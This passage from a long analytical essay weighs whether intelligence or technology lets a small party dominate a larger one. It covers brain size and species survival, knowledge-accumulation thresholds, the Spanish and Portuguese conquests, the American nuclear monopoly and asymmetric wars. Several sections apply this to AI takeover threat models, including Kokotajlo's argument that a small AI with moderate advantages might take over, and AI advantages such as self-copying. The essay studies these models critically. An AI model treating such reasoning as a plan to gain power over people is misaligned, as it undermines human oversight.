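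With four conditions, we can find at least one that almost any animal lacks, so the table is weaker evidence than it looks. A proper test needs a species that had all four. Neanderthals come closest, with hands, fire, long childhoods, brains about as large as ours, and stone tools that took skill to make. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years without gaining anything like the control modern humans have over other species, and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Either the four conditions are not enough for dominance, or they take a very long time to produce it.

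### Brains and survival

Biologists have tested the more modest claim that cleverer animals cope better when their surroundings change. They usually measure cleverness by relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body size.

People have released mammals outside their native ranges hundreds of times, which provides a rough natural experiment. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) analysed 446 introductions of 66 species, of which 343 produced a lasting population. Species with relatively large brains did better, even when the analysis accounted for the number of animals released and the number of habitats each species could use. Doubling relative brain size would raise a 77% chance of success to an estimated 86% or 93%, depending on whether the paper's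 logarithms are base ten or natural. Absolute brain size made no detectable difference.

Earlier work had linked larger brains to success in settling new regions among birds, and Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found the same link among amphibians and reptiles in six of seven world regions, all except Australasia. But the evidence is inconsistent. In *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, a self-described "cursory" model of parrots in the United States found that the time since a species was first introduced predicted whether it settled, but brain size did not. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* lists small-brained pigeons and rails among the common colonisers, alongside crows and parrots.

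The evidence on whether larger brains protect species from extinction is also mixed. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living mammals with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. The survivors' brains were 53% larger than those of extinct mammals of similar size when the comparison allowed for differences between orders, but only 14% larger when it fully accounted for evolutionary relationships. Body size mattered more. Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby (2026), in *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands*, found that relative brain size had no significant effect on extinction among 10,591 bird species. In their model, a 10-kilogram island bird had an 89% chance of prehistoric extinction, compared with 13% for a 100-gram one. But they had brain measurements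 for only about 4% of the extinct species and 28% of the living ones, and estimated the rest from close relatives, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Among living mammals, a large brain seems to have become a liability. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Eric Abelson's study of 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. He found that relatively large brains lowered the odds of extinction, except among the largest tenth of species. His earlier study of living mammals had found that relatively large brains raised those odds.

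Slow breeding probably explains much of the change. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, found that across 474 living species, large brains were linked to a higher risk of extinction only indirectly, through longer pregnancies and later weaning. Among primates, there was also a direct link. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, found that in 18 wild primate species, the young of larger-brained species were more likely to survive to breeding age. But the largest-brained primates breed so slowly that their numbers would barely grow under ideal conditions, so they can withstand very few losses to hunters.

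Brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found essentially no correlation between brain size and innovation across 144 bird species. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* tested 203 birds of 15 species and found that brain size correlated with skill at extracting hidden food, but not with self-control or the ability to learn and relearn simple associations.

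Ducatez and his co-authors collected more than 3,800 published reports of wild birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques. Across 8,641 species, those with reported innovations were at lower risk of extinction. Innovation helped birds cope with habitat loss but gave no detectable protection against overexploitation or invasive species.

### From survival to control

A bird that learns to eat something new can survive the loss of a forest, but it cannot stop people from cutting the forest down. Abelson told ScienceAlert that there is "no cognitive solution" for mammals whose forest is being bulldozed. All these studies measure whether a species persists, which rats and rabbits do very well. A species needs only enough food and enough surviving young to persist, but to control other species it must be able to change what they can do. A modest link between brain size and survival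 is therefore no reason to expect still larger brains to bring control.

Clever animals may also have little reason to fight for control. Another commenter on the forum essay points to the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious violence. In the game, two animals want a resource worth *V*. Hawks fight for it, while Doves back down or share, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury of size *C*. If *C* is larger than *V*, the proportion of Hawks in the population settles at *V*/*C*. With a meal worth 2 and an injury of size 10, only a fifth of the animals are Hawks.

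The game describes evenly matched rivals, usually of the same species, so it explains restraint among stags better than it explains relations between chimpanzees and leopards. But it also suggests why weapons might matter so much. A hunter who can kill from a distance has a much smaller *C*, and once *C* falls below *V*, fighting is always the better choice.

### A threshold for intelligence

The forum essayist suspects that a qualitative divide separates humans from other animals, and that extra intelligence brings dominance only when it takes a species across that divide. This would explain why chimpanzees gain so little power from being cleverer than leopards. Commenters place the divide at different points, such as making weapons better than other animals' natural ones, having shelter and stored food, or accumulating knowledge.

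The weapons version has trouble with the dates, because hominins had spears for hundreds of thousands of years before the great extinctions. Accumulated knowledge fits the delay better, and a simple model shows how. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of the previous generation's knowledge *K*, discovers a fixed amount *i* unaided, and discovers a further *gK* by building on what it already knows:

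*K*ₜ₊₁ = (*r* + *g*)*K*ₜ + *i*

Knowledge levels off at *i*/(1 − *r* − *g*) if *r* + *g* is less than 1, and keeps growing if the sum is more than 1.

Suppose two species both keep 95% of what their parents knew, but one has a *g* of 0.04 and the other 0.06. Starting from nothing, after 100 generations the first has 63 times what a single generation could discover unaided, and the second has 170 times. After 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, the first has levelled off at 100 times and the second has reached about 2.1 million times. A small difference in ability eventually produces an enormous difference in knowledge, though it might not seem important to an observer for the first few thousand years.

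These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out everything that could slow discovery. It shows that a threshold is possible, but not that humans crossed one. A threshold would predict the weak link between brains and success in other animals, but so would any theory that treats humans as an exception. A real test would require a second species that crossed the threshold, or an experiment that pushed a species across it.

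### Is there a second threshold above humans?

The threshold reply preserves the claim that intelligence made humans dominant, but it weakens the inference that anything smarter than humans would dominate us. If extra intelligence brings dominance only when one party is above a threshold and the other is below it, a mind could be much smarter than ours and still not dominate us, just as chimpanzees are smarter than leopards but do not dominate them. The second species argument would then need another threshold above human ability, and nobody has observed one. The forum essayist thinks such a threshold could exist but has seen no good reason to be 90% confident that it does.

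Commenters suggest several advantages an AI might have over humans, such as not ageing, being able to copy itself, or having expert knowledge of every field at once. These would be large advantages, but we can only guess whether any would matter as much as the difference between accumulating knowledge and losing most of it. One sceptic argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so an AI could differ from humans only in speed.

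The model supports the sceptic up to a point, because once *r* + *g* exceeds 1, further increases only make growth faster. But speed alone might be enough for a newcomer to leave humans far behind, without crossing a second threshold. If two groups start level and one adds 1% to its knowledge each generation while the other adds 9%, the second is about 2,000 times ahead after 100 generations. The faster group's generations might also be much shorter. Because the groups start level, though, the slower one would have some time to copy the faster one or resist it.

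### One success

Humans differ from other animals in many ways at once, including upright walking, speech, cooking, long childhoods and cooperation among strangers. Ten such traits would form 1,023 possible combinations, and the human case is consistent with any of them being the explanation. One commenter on the essay adds luck in climate or geography. Biologists can usually narrow down the possibilities by comparing independent cases. Powered flight, for example, evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so they can look for what the fliers had in common. They can't do this for advanced technology because it has appeared in only one lineage, which we picked out because it succeeded.

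The failures of other clever animals seem more informative than our own success, because a species that asks this question is probably a dominant one, while crows and dolphins did not have to fail for us to be here. Suppose there are five other clever lineages, none of them dominant, and we start by treating every success rate as equally plausible. Excluding humans, the best estimate of the rate falls from 1/2 to 1/7. With ten lineages it falls to 1/12, and nobody knows whether five or ten is the right count.

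Observer selection also affects the evidence from species that have not become dominant. If the first species to dominate tends to hold back the others, whoever asks the question will find no rivals, even if most clever lineages would eventually have become dominant.

Dolphins and their close relatives have had very large brains for their size for about 15 million years, since long before the first hominins. If intelligence usually led to dominance within a few million years, the first species to ask this question would probably look back on a shorter history of clever animals. The long history is decent evidence that intelligence alone is not enough, at least in the sea, where dolphins also lacked hands and fire.

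## Did better technology let small forces conquer large societies?

Humans are the only species to have become dominant through technology, but human societies with unequal tools have fought many wars. Both sides had the same kind of body and brain, so a small force that conquered a large society would be good evidence for the power of tools and knowledge, unless it won for some other reason.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives a fuller argument based largely on the Spanish conquests that Fox raised in Grace's reading group. In the early sixteenth century, before Europe's scientific and industrial revolutions, three small European expeditions took control of much larger societies or their ports. Kokotajlo infers that a small AI might take over the world with only moderate advantages. He warns that he is not a historian and that such cases can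 suggest conclusions about AI but can't prove them.

### Three small expeditions

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had over 200,000 people and stood on an island in a lake. Its ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards in, and they took him hostage. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned with a far larger army and took the city in August 1521.

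Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men. He ambushed the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting, ruled through him for months and then killed him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque planned to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He failed to take Aden in 1513 and never closed the Red Sea to his rivals, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in writing that he had carried out his plan by that year.

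Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains these conquests. Steel armour, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men still died and gunpowder ran short. Afonso's enemies also had guns, and in several battles they had more than he did. Kokotajlo imagines that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did.

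Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from experience. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent about a century attacking ports and building forts around Africa. Atahualpa knew nothing of Mexico and made much the same mistake as Moctezuma. Kokotajlo later contrasted this with Japan in the 1850s, whose government had learned from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming to force the country open. Japan kept its independence and modernised, though he doubts that good information was the main reason.

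However, the thought experiment removes more than cunning. Five hundred warriors from one Mexican city would have had old enemies in other cities, and nobody would have expected a distant king to send more ships. We also have only intuition about how they would have done. In a somewhat similar real case, the Hawaiian chief Kamehameha obtained cannons, muskets and two British advisers, and had conquered most of the Hawaiian islands by 1795. But he already led thousands of warriors, so his success is weak evidence of what 500 could do.

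Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He argues that three such victories by people from one corner of Europe can't be coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. But they failed more often than he allows. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four got back. The Spanish and Portuguese also failed to conquer the Angolan kingdom of Ndongo, as the economic historian Philip Hoffman notes in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). The victories still need explaining, but small expeditions did not generally win.

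### Who fought whom

Most of the numbers come from the conquistadors. HistoryNet treats these numbers as approximations at best, because the accounts differ and their writers exaggerated. The table uses Hoffman's figures for the American battles, except for the Aztec range, which comes from Kokotajlo. The lower counts of attackers at Malacca, a port in present-day Malaysia, come from Military Wiki, and the higher ones come from doc.surf's *Capture of Malacca (1511)*.

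| Battle | Europeans | Non-European allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malacca, 1511 | 700 to 1,500 | 300 to 800 | About 20,000 |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 904 | About 75,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 167 | None | 5,000 to 6,000 |
| Cuzco, 1536 | 190 | Some | Over 100,000 |

Europeans made up little more than 1% of the besieging force at Tenochtitlan, so the siege was mainly a war between indigenous armies. At Malacca, the defenders outnumbered the attackers by about 20 to 1 using the lower count of attackers, or 9 to 1 using the higher. Cajamarca, where Pizarro captured Atahualpa, is the best example of a tiny force beating a large one without help.

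### Steel, horses, guns and boats

A simple model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) helps explain how Pizarro's men could win at Cajamarca. Suppose a side has *N* fighters of quality *q*. If they fight hand to hand, one opponent at a time, the side's strength is *qN*. If everyone can shoot at everyone else, its strength is *qN*², because a larger side fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more people.

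Pizarro had 167 men against 5,500. To match them, each of his men had to be worth about 33 opponents in hand-to-hand fighting, or nearly 1,100 in a shooting battle. Atahualpa's escort came largely unarmed and was packed into a walled square, where few of them could reach a Spaniard at once. A ratio of 33 is believable for armoured horsemen against unarmed men on foot, but much less so against an army that was ready to fight. Surprise and the choice of place therefore mattered as much as steel weapons and armour.

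Guns probably mattered less than Kokotajlo's account of the ambush suggests. He writes that Pizarro killed the escort with a volley of gunfire, but Hoffman thinks Pizarro's greatest advantage was the swords and lances of his horsemen, along with their discipline and experience. More than half of the men had probably fought Native Americans before. After reading more about Mexico, Kokotajlo ranked horses first, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns.

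Most of the technologies that gave the Spanish an advantage in Mexico and Peru were old inventions. A Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages there, so in some respects the Spanish were more than a thousand years ahead. Kokotajlo therefore seems to understate the gap when he describes the conquerors' technology as better but "not that much better". His description fits the Portuguese in Asia well.

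Horses became less useful to the Spaniards once the Incas learned where to fight them. When Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536, his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco.

Boats were crucial at Tenochtitlan. Narrow causeways joined the city to the shore, and the defenders could remove the bridges and shoot from canoes at anyone on the causeways. Cortés had workers build 13 small armed galleys, called brigantines, some fifty miles away. The brigantines defeated the canoes, protected the men on the causeways, cut off the city's food and shelled buildings from its canals. They were the most sophisticated weapon of the campaign, but they would have been useless without thousands of indigenous allies, who carried them in pieces across rugged country to the lake and cut gaps in the causeways to let them through.

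### Allies and hostages

In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls the tale of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a "blatant falsehood". The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs fought Cortés before joining him. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country.

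The Spaniards badly needed their Tlaxcalan allies after the retreat of 1520. According to the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico*, the survivors complained that they had to pay for food and water with gold, until Tlaxcalan leaders came to reassure them and help treat their wounds. Federico Navarrete, writing for Noticonquista (2021), adds that Tlaxcala then demanded more in return for renewing the alliance. He regards Cortés's story that the local people always followed his orders as almost fictitious. Cortés did not have decisive power at that point, since his allies could have destroyed him.

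Hoffman accepts that allies were crucial but treats the alliance as evidence that Spanish weapons mattered. He argues that Tlaxcala chose Cortés because neither could take Tenochtitlan alone. The Spaniards could break open the Aztec lines, and large numbers of warriors could then pour through the gap. This is a good reply to the claim that the weapons were irrelevant, because the Tlaxcaltecs had faced them in battle and knew their value. But it only explains why 900 Spaniards were worth having as partners, not how they could have won without the rest of the 76,000-strong force.

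Carballo explains that the allies did not expect Spain to govern them directly, because a dominant city in central Mexico normally collected tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone. The alliance won the war, but the Spaniards later gained most from the victory. Spain gradually imposed its rule on the region, although Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century.

Pizarro had no allies when he captured Atahualpa, but he arrived at a good time, as Atahualpa had only just defeated his brother in a civil war. Once the Spaniards held the emperor, his subjects hesitated to attack for fear of getting him killed, and many obeyed the orders he gave as a prisoner. Pizarro later needed help from some of the Inca generals to take Cuzco. Hostage-taking works best against a society in which millions of people obey one man. Hoffman notes that Europeans had a much harder time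 with less hierarchical peoples, such as the nomads of the North American plains, who also adopted some European weapons.

Existing hierarchies also let a small number of Spaniards rule. In the 1570s Spanish America had 8 to 10 million indigenous people and only about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry. The conquerors took over the top of those hierarchies and lived on tribute and forced labour.

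### How much did smallpox matter?

Kokotajlo's early critics thought he had left out the main cause, disease. Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases had ruined the Aztec chain of command and set off the Inca civil war. He pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. In response, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading what he called "three giant history books".

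One of his reasons was that even if disease kills 90% of a society 10,000 times the size of the force that defeats it, the force has still defeated a society 1,000 times its size. Barnett replied that a society that has lost 90% of its people can hardly function, so its strength falls by more than 90%. He is probably right, but the 90% decline took generations, so it is the wrong figure for the conquest itself. Kokotajlo later put the loss during the conquest at nearer 50%. According to demographic research that Hoffman cites, the population failed to recover largely because the conquerors uprooted families and forced people to work away from home.

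Kokotajlo's other argument is that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in late 1520, after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage and allied with Tlaxcala. It killed people on both sides, and enough Aztec warriors survived to defend the city for three months. But the epidemic may still have given Cortés an advantage. It killed Moctezuma's successor, leaving a new, inexperienced ruler to face the siege, and when it killed allied leaders, Cortés could replace them with men loyal to him.

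The evidence from Peru is less clear. An epidemic killed the previous Inca emperor and helped start the civil war, but Hoffman cites doubts that smallpox could have arrived before Pizarro. Whatever the disease was, the worst of it had passed by 1532.

Kokotajlo dropped his caveat too quickly. Even after his reading, he was confident only that Cortés would have had a better than 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and thought the chance might be above 50%. At those odds, disease could easily have decided the war. One of Kokotajlo's main sources was William Prescott's history from the 1840s, which relies heavily on Spanish accounts. He concluded from it that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before the epidemic, but Navarrete distrusts this part of the story.

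Portuguese victories in Asia are better evidence that Europeans could win without help from disease, since their opponents had the same immunity. But the victories were much smaller. Afonso took ports rather than empires, and at Malacca politics also helped him. The sultan was unpopular, a dissatisfied merchant smuggled out letters from Portuguese prisoners, and EBSCO describes a lull in the attack while Afonso tried to negotiate with other merchants. The blog Weapons and Warfare reports that even a very large Portuguese expedition had only 2,000 or 3,000 Portuguese and mixed-race soldiers, typically with at least as many local auxiliaries, on ships with mainly Indian crews.

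### Was Europe ahead before 1800?

The argument over Afonso is part of a larger one about why Europeans came to rule so much of the world. The historian Geoffrey Parker is the best-known defender of the *military revolution* thesis. Sarah Kinkel (2019) summarizes the thesis in a review of *Empires of the Weak*: the spread of guns and new kinds of fortress between 1450 and 1750 made European rulers raise larger, better-trained armies and build bureaucracies to manage them. Parker and others argue that this gave Europe a military lead well before the Industrial Revolution.

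Hoffman explains the lead by comparing Europe to a tournament. Its kings fought constantly for territory, money and glory, spent enormous sums in the hope of winning, and learned from their mistakes. In the 1780s military spending took over 7% of national income in France and 12% in Britain, well over twice the level in China. Guns were also new enough that they could still be improved a lot. From the sixteenth century Europeans exported firearms to the rest of the world, and Asian rulers hired European experts. By 1800 Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land, although Europe makes up only 8% of it. Hoffman says in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence".

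The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes much of this in *Gunboat Diplomacy*. He finds that Europeans had no general superiority on land over Asian or African opponents until the late 1700s, and he treats Mesoamerica as an exception, where disease helped the Europeans a great deal. Asian states could also send much larger forces overseas than European states could. Between 1405 and 1433, Ming China sent expeditions of up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa, and Japan landed well over 100,000 troops in Korea in the 1590s. No European power could send as many troops overseas as Japan had until the nineteenth century.

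Another of Sharman's papers, *Myths of military revolution*, points out that European expeditions overseas lacked the features of the supposed revolution. Cortés and Afonso did not lead the huge state armies that fought in Europe. Sharman thinks early expansion depended on local allies and, even more, on deference to powerful Asian and African rulers. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*, Portugal and the Habsburgs did commit large forces to North Africa but gained little. The Omanis took Mombasa from Portugal in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications.

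Sharman accepts that Europeans were better at fighting on the open sea. They had hulls built for the rough North Atlantic, rigging that let them sail closer to the wind, and cannons that could sink a ship by hitting it at the waterline, so they could fight from beyond the reach of boarding parties. They lost much of this advantage close to shore and in rivers. Sharman adds that Europeans won the Asian seas "largely by default", because most of the great Asian rulers took little interest in them. One ruler in Gujarat dismissed wars at sea as a matter for merchants.

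The dispute is partly about what "technology" means. Hoffman includes tactics, training, supply and administration because he wants the word to cover everything that made victory more likely. These things did work together, but such a broad definition makes it hard for any victory to count as evidence against technology's importance. Yudkowsky's use of "intelligence" creates a similar problem for human achievements in general. The two accounts are easier to reconcile with a narrower definition of technology. Hoffman cites research suggesting that by 1700 European warships were probably better than Chinese ones, but European infantry drill was no better.

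Sharman therefore seems right about land warfare in Asia before the late eighteenth century. Europeans held 35% of the world's land by 1800, but this was mostly the Americas and Russian territory, and it included few of Asia's most populous states. But he may underestimate the advantage at sea, because ships could keep a small garrison alive. In 1568 the Portuguese and their allies held the fort at Malacca against a besieging force ten times as large.

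### Omdurman and the industrial gap

Industrial technology shifted the balance of power on land toward Europeans. Repeating rifles and machine guns let one soldier fire far more often. Steamers let Europeans take their naval guns up rivers, and in 1842, during the First Opium War, they helped a British fleet up the Yangtze. Quinine, a treatment for malaria, helped Europeans survive in tropical Africa, where disease had previously protected the defenders. By 1914 Europeans controlled or had once controlled 84% of the world's land.

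The battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, shows how large the gap in weapons had become. On 2 September 1898 Herbert Kitchener's army of about 26,000 men met about 50,000 followers of the Khalifa Abdullahi, who ruled the country. Kitchener's men had magazine rifles, artillery and Maxim machine guns, and gunboats on the Nile supported them. Many of the Khalifa's men had rifles, but mostly older ones, and others carried spears and swords. They attacked across open ground in daylight, and hardly any reached Kitchener's line. Nearly 11,000 of them died that day, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side.

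Kitchener destroyed the main army of a state in a morning, whereas Cortés needed three months and tens of thousands of allies to take Tenochtitlan. Lanchester's model shows how faster and more accurate fire can make up for smaller numbers. In a shooting battle, a force outnumbered two to one needs soldiers only four times as effective to match its enemy. Kitchener's soldiers, with their artillery and machine guns, were far more effective than that.

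Omdurman is better evidence for the power of weapons than for the power of small forces. Kitchener had half as many men as the Khalifa, and about two-thirds of his men were Egyptian or Sudanese. His campaign had begun in 1896, and he had built a railway across the Nubian Desert to bring up supplies and sections of gunboats. In 1883, followers of the movement that the Khalifa later led had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 that had modern rifles and artillery but had marched far from its supplies.

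Britain relied on local soldiers elsewhere too. The Battle of Plassey in 1757 opened the way to British rule in Bengal. Robert Clive's roughly 3,000 men, most of them Indian, faced around 50,000, but Clive had already made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, an opposing commander who held back much of the army. Indian soldiers also outnumbered British ones in the armies that conquered most of the rest of India. Industrial weapons made Europeans much harder to beat in open battle, but Europeans still needed local partners, and several stronger powers later lost wars despite winning such battles.

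### What the conquerors had besides technology

If "technology alone" means success without a powerful body, these wars can't test it, because differences in physical strength didn't decide them. The Spaniards, for example, were not meaningfully stronger than the Aztecs.

The stricter reading, which also rules out superior numbers, allies and lucky disasters, has only limited support. Tenochtitlan does not meet it because the Spanish relied on allies, even if smallpox made no difference. Cajamarca comes closest, but although Pizarro captured the Inca ruler there, he needed Inca partners and the divisions left by a civil war to gain control of the empire. Malacca shows that a modest force could take and hold a port without help from an epidemic, though it still had auxiliaries and contacts inside the city. At Omdurman, technology accounted for most of the killing, but the army using it was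 large and backed by an empire.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small group with better tools, more experience and skilful diplomacy can sometimes take control of a much larger society. This is better supported than the stricter reading because he never claimed that technology was enough. His cases are good evidence that a conqueror doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else combined.

The cases provide almost no evidence on the last reading, in which the conqueror has no body. All these commanders could walk into a room, hold a prisoner and eat local food. They also came from societies that had already made their ships and weapons, and after Cortés lost most of what he had brought, people in Tlaxcala took in his men.

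## When has superior technology failed to bring lasting control?

Victory at Omdurman gave Britain more than half a century of rule over Sudan, but other powers with far better weapons than their opponents gained much less. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe. American forces in Vietnam and Soviet forces in Afghanistan later won most of their battles but eventually withdrew.

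### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had very few bombs at the start of its nuclear monopoly. The US Department of Energy declassified the American figures below in 1993. The Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament group.

| Year | American warheads | Combined American yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
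| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |

Fox thought the United States might have had a decisive advantage in the first year of the bomb, but that was when it had the fewest bombs. Older estimates of the stockpile were higher, with Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* giving 32 bombs for 1947 and 110 for 1948. Even most American politicians did not know the number. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained in 1949 that only a few people could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

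Gartner lists all the early weapons as aircraft bombs, since nobody had a long-range missile that could carry one. In mid-1948 the air force had only about 30 B-29 bombers modified to carry them, and a team of several dozen men needed about two days to assemble each bomb.

In May 1949 a US military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more than twice as many bombs as the United States had owned in 1948. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but it did not expect the attack alone to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. That judgment seems realistic, given the losses the Soviet Union had just survived in the war with Germany.

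The atomic bomb probably hastened Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war. It may also have discouraged Stalin from attacking western Europe, but we can't test this without knowing whether he wanted to. It didn't stop the Soviet Union from rejecting the American plan for international control of atomic energy, backing the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or blockading West Berlin that June. The United States supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain, but those planes could not carry atomic bombs.

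Until about 1948, the United States lacked the capacity to impose its will on the Soviet Union, so its restraint is little evidence that it was unwilling to do so. The Korean War is better evidence. When Chinese troops drove American-led forces south in late 1950, the United States had about 60 times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and China had none. President Truman still did not use any. His allies objected, and his government feared a wider war and wanted to keep the bombs for the defence of Europe.

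The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. Soviet scientists worked from a description of the Nagasaki bomb that spies, notably the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed to them, and they also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. By CNDP's figures, the United States still had about 13 times as many warheads in 1960, but the Soviet Union had 1,605, enough to threaten terrible retaliation.

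### Two centuries of unequal wars

Political scientists have counted how often the stronger side wins an *asymmetric conflict*, a war in which one side has far greater material resources than the other. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars between 1800 and 1998 that caused an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences puts his sample at 197 conflicts. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population *P* by the size of its armed forces *F*, then halved the stronger side's total because great powers have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if

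*P*₁*F*₁ / 2 ≥ 5 × *P*₂*F*₂

where side 1 is the stronger. Multiplication makes this threshold lower than it looks, since a country with a little over three times its opponent's population and three times its troops would qualify. Vietnam is far above it. The United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, against 19 million and 256,000 in North Vietnam, which gives a ratio of about 50 to 1.

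The formula leaves out technology. The results therefore show how often large states beat small ones, and they bear on weapons only because the larger state usually had better ones too. Arreguín-Toft's book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, gives the stronger side's record in four periods:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
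| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The original study counted stalemates as losses for the stronger side, so the weaker side did not win outright in all the remaining wars.

Arreguín-Toft explains the results by whether the two sides used the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one targets the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, which includes killing civilians, putting them in concentration camps and bombing targets of no military value. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars between sides with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years instead of 2.69.

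This is suggestive, but the evidence is thinner than the percentages imply. According to a reading note from the French Ministry of Defence (2013), only 22 of the 173 wars behind the book's nearly identical results had opposite approaches. The coding is also partly circular. Arreguín-Toft classed a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker accepted civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast doubt on whether the bombing worked, so a campaign that seemed to be working was less likely to count as a mismatch.

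His theory also explains little of the trend. Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of the total in 1800–1849 to 22.2% after 1950. If the stronger side's win rate had stayed constant within each kind of matchup, that rise would have lowered its overall win rate by less than seven percentage points, but the rate fell by 39 points.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that great powers won 81% of those before the First World War but only 40% of those after it. They attribute much of this decline to technology itself. Nineteenth-century armies took much of their food and fodder from local people, often by force, and so learned who lived where and who hated whom. Modern armies ride in armoured vehicles and bring fuel and spare parts from home. Lyall and Wilson argue that this leaves them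 with too little information to tell insurgents from everyone else.

For wars after 1917, one study estimated that moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter of armies cut a state's chance of victory by 50%, with a margin of error from 7 to 89%. Facing insurgents who had both foreign aid and a refuge abroad cut it by 87%, and being a foreign occupier cut it by 59%. These figures are rough. The margin of error for foreign support runs to 119%, which is impossible because a probability cannot fall by more than 100%. Mountainous terrain, which many people think helps guerrillas, made no detectable difference.

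Later researchers have not settled the matter. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, challenges explanations based on how armies are organised or on how deadly and motivated insurgents are, and looks to colonial history instead. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, cites work by Caverley and Sechser that also linked mechanisation to longer and less successful campaigns. In newer data for 1989 to 2016, he found no link between mechanisation and the number of civilians governments killed, but rebels killed more civilians when they faced more mechanised armies. He thinks armoured vehicles make an army worse informed but better at fighting, and that the weakened rebels then turn to coercion to get supplies.

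Guerrillas also lose more often than their reputation suggests. In *Does Warfare Matter*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) examined 147 civil wars fought between 1944 and 2004. In those where weak rebels avoided open battle with a stronger state, governments won 66%, rebels won 11% and 22% ended in a draw. These wars lasted more than nine years on average, and Balcells and Kalyvas suspect that people mistake length for success and remember a few famous cases such as Cuba and Vietnam. The finding was less robust in their second dataset. The contrast with Lyall and Wilson's 40% makes some sense if many of the great powers' defeats happened abroad, because a government fighting at home has nowhere to withdraw to.

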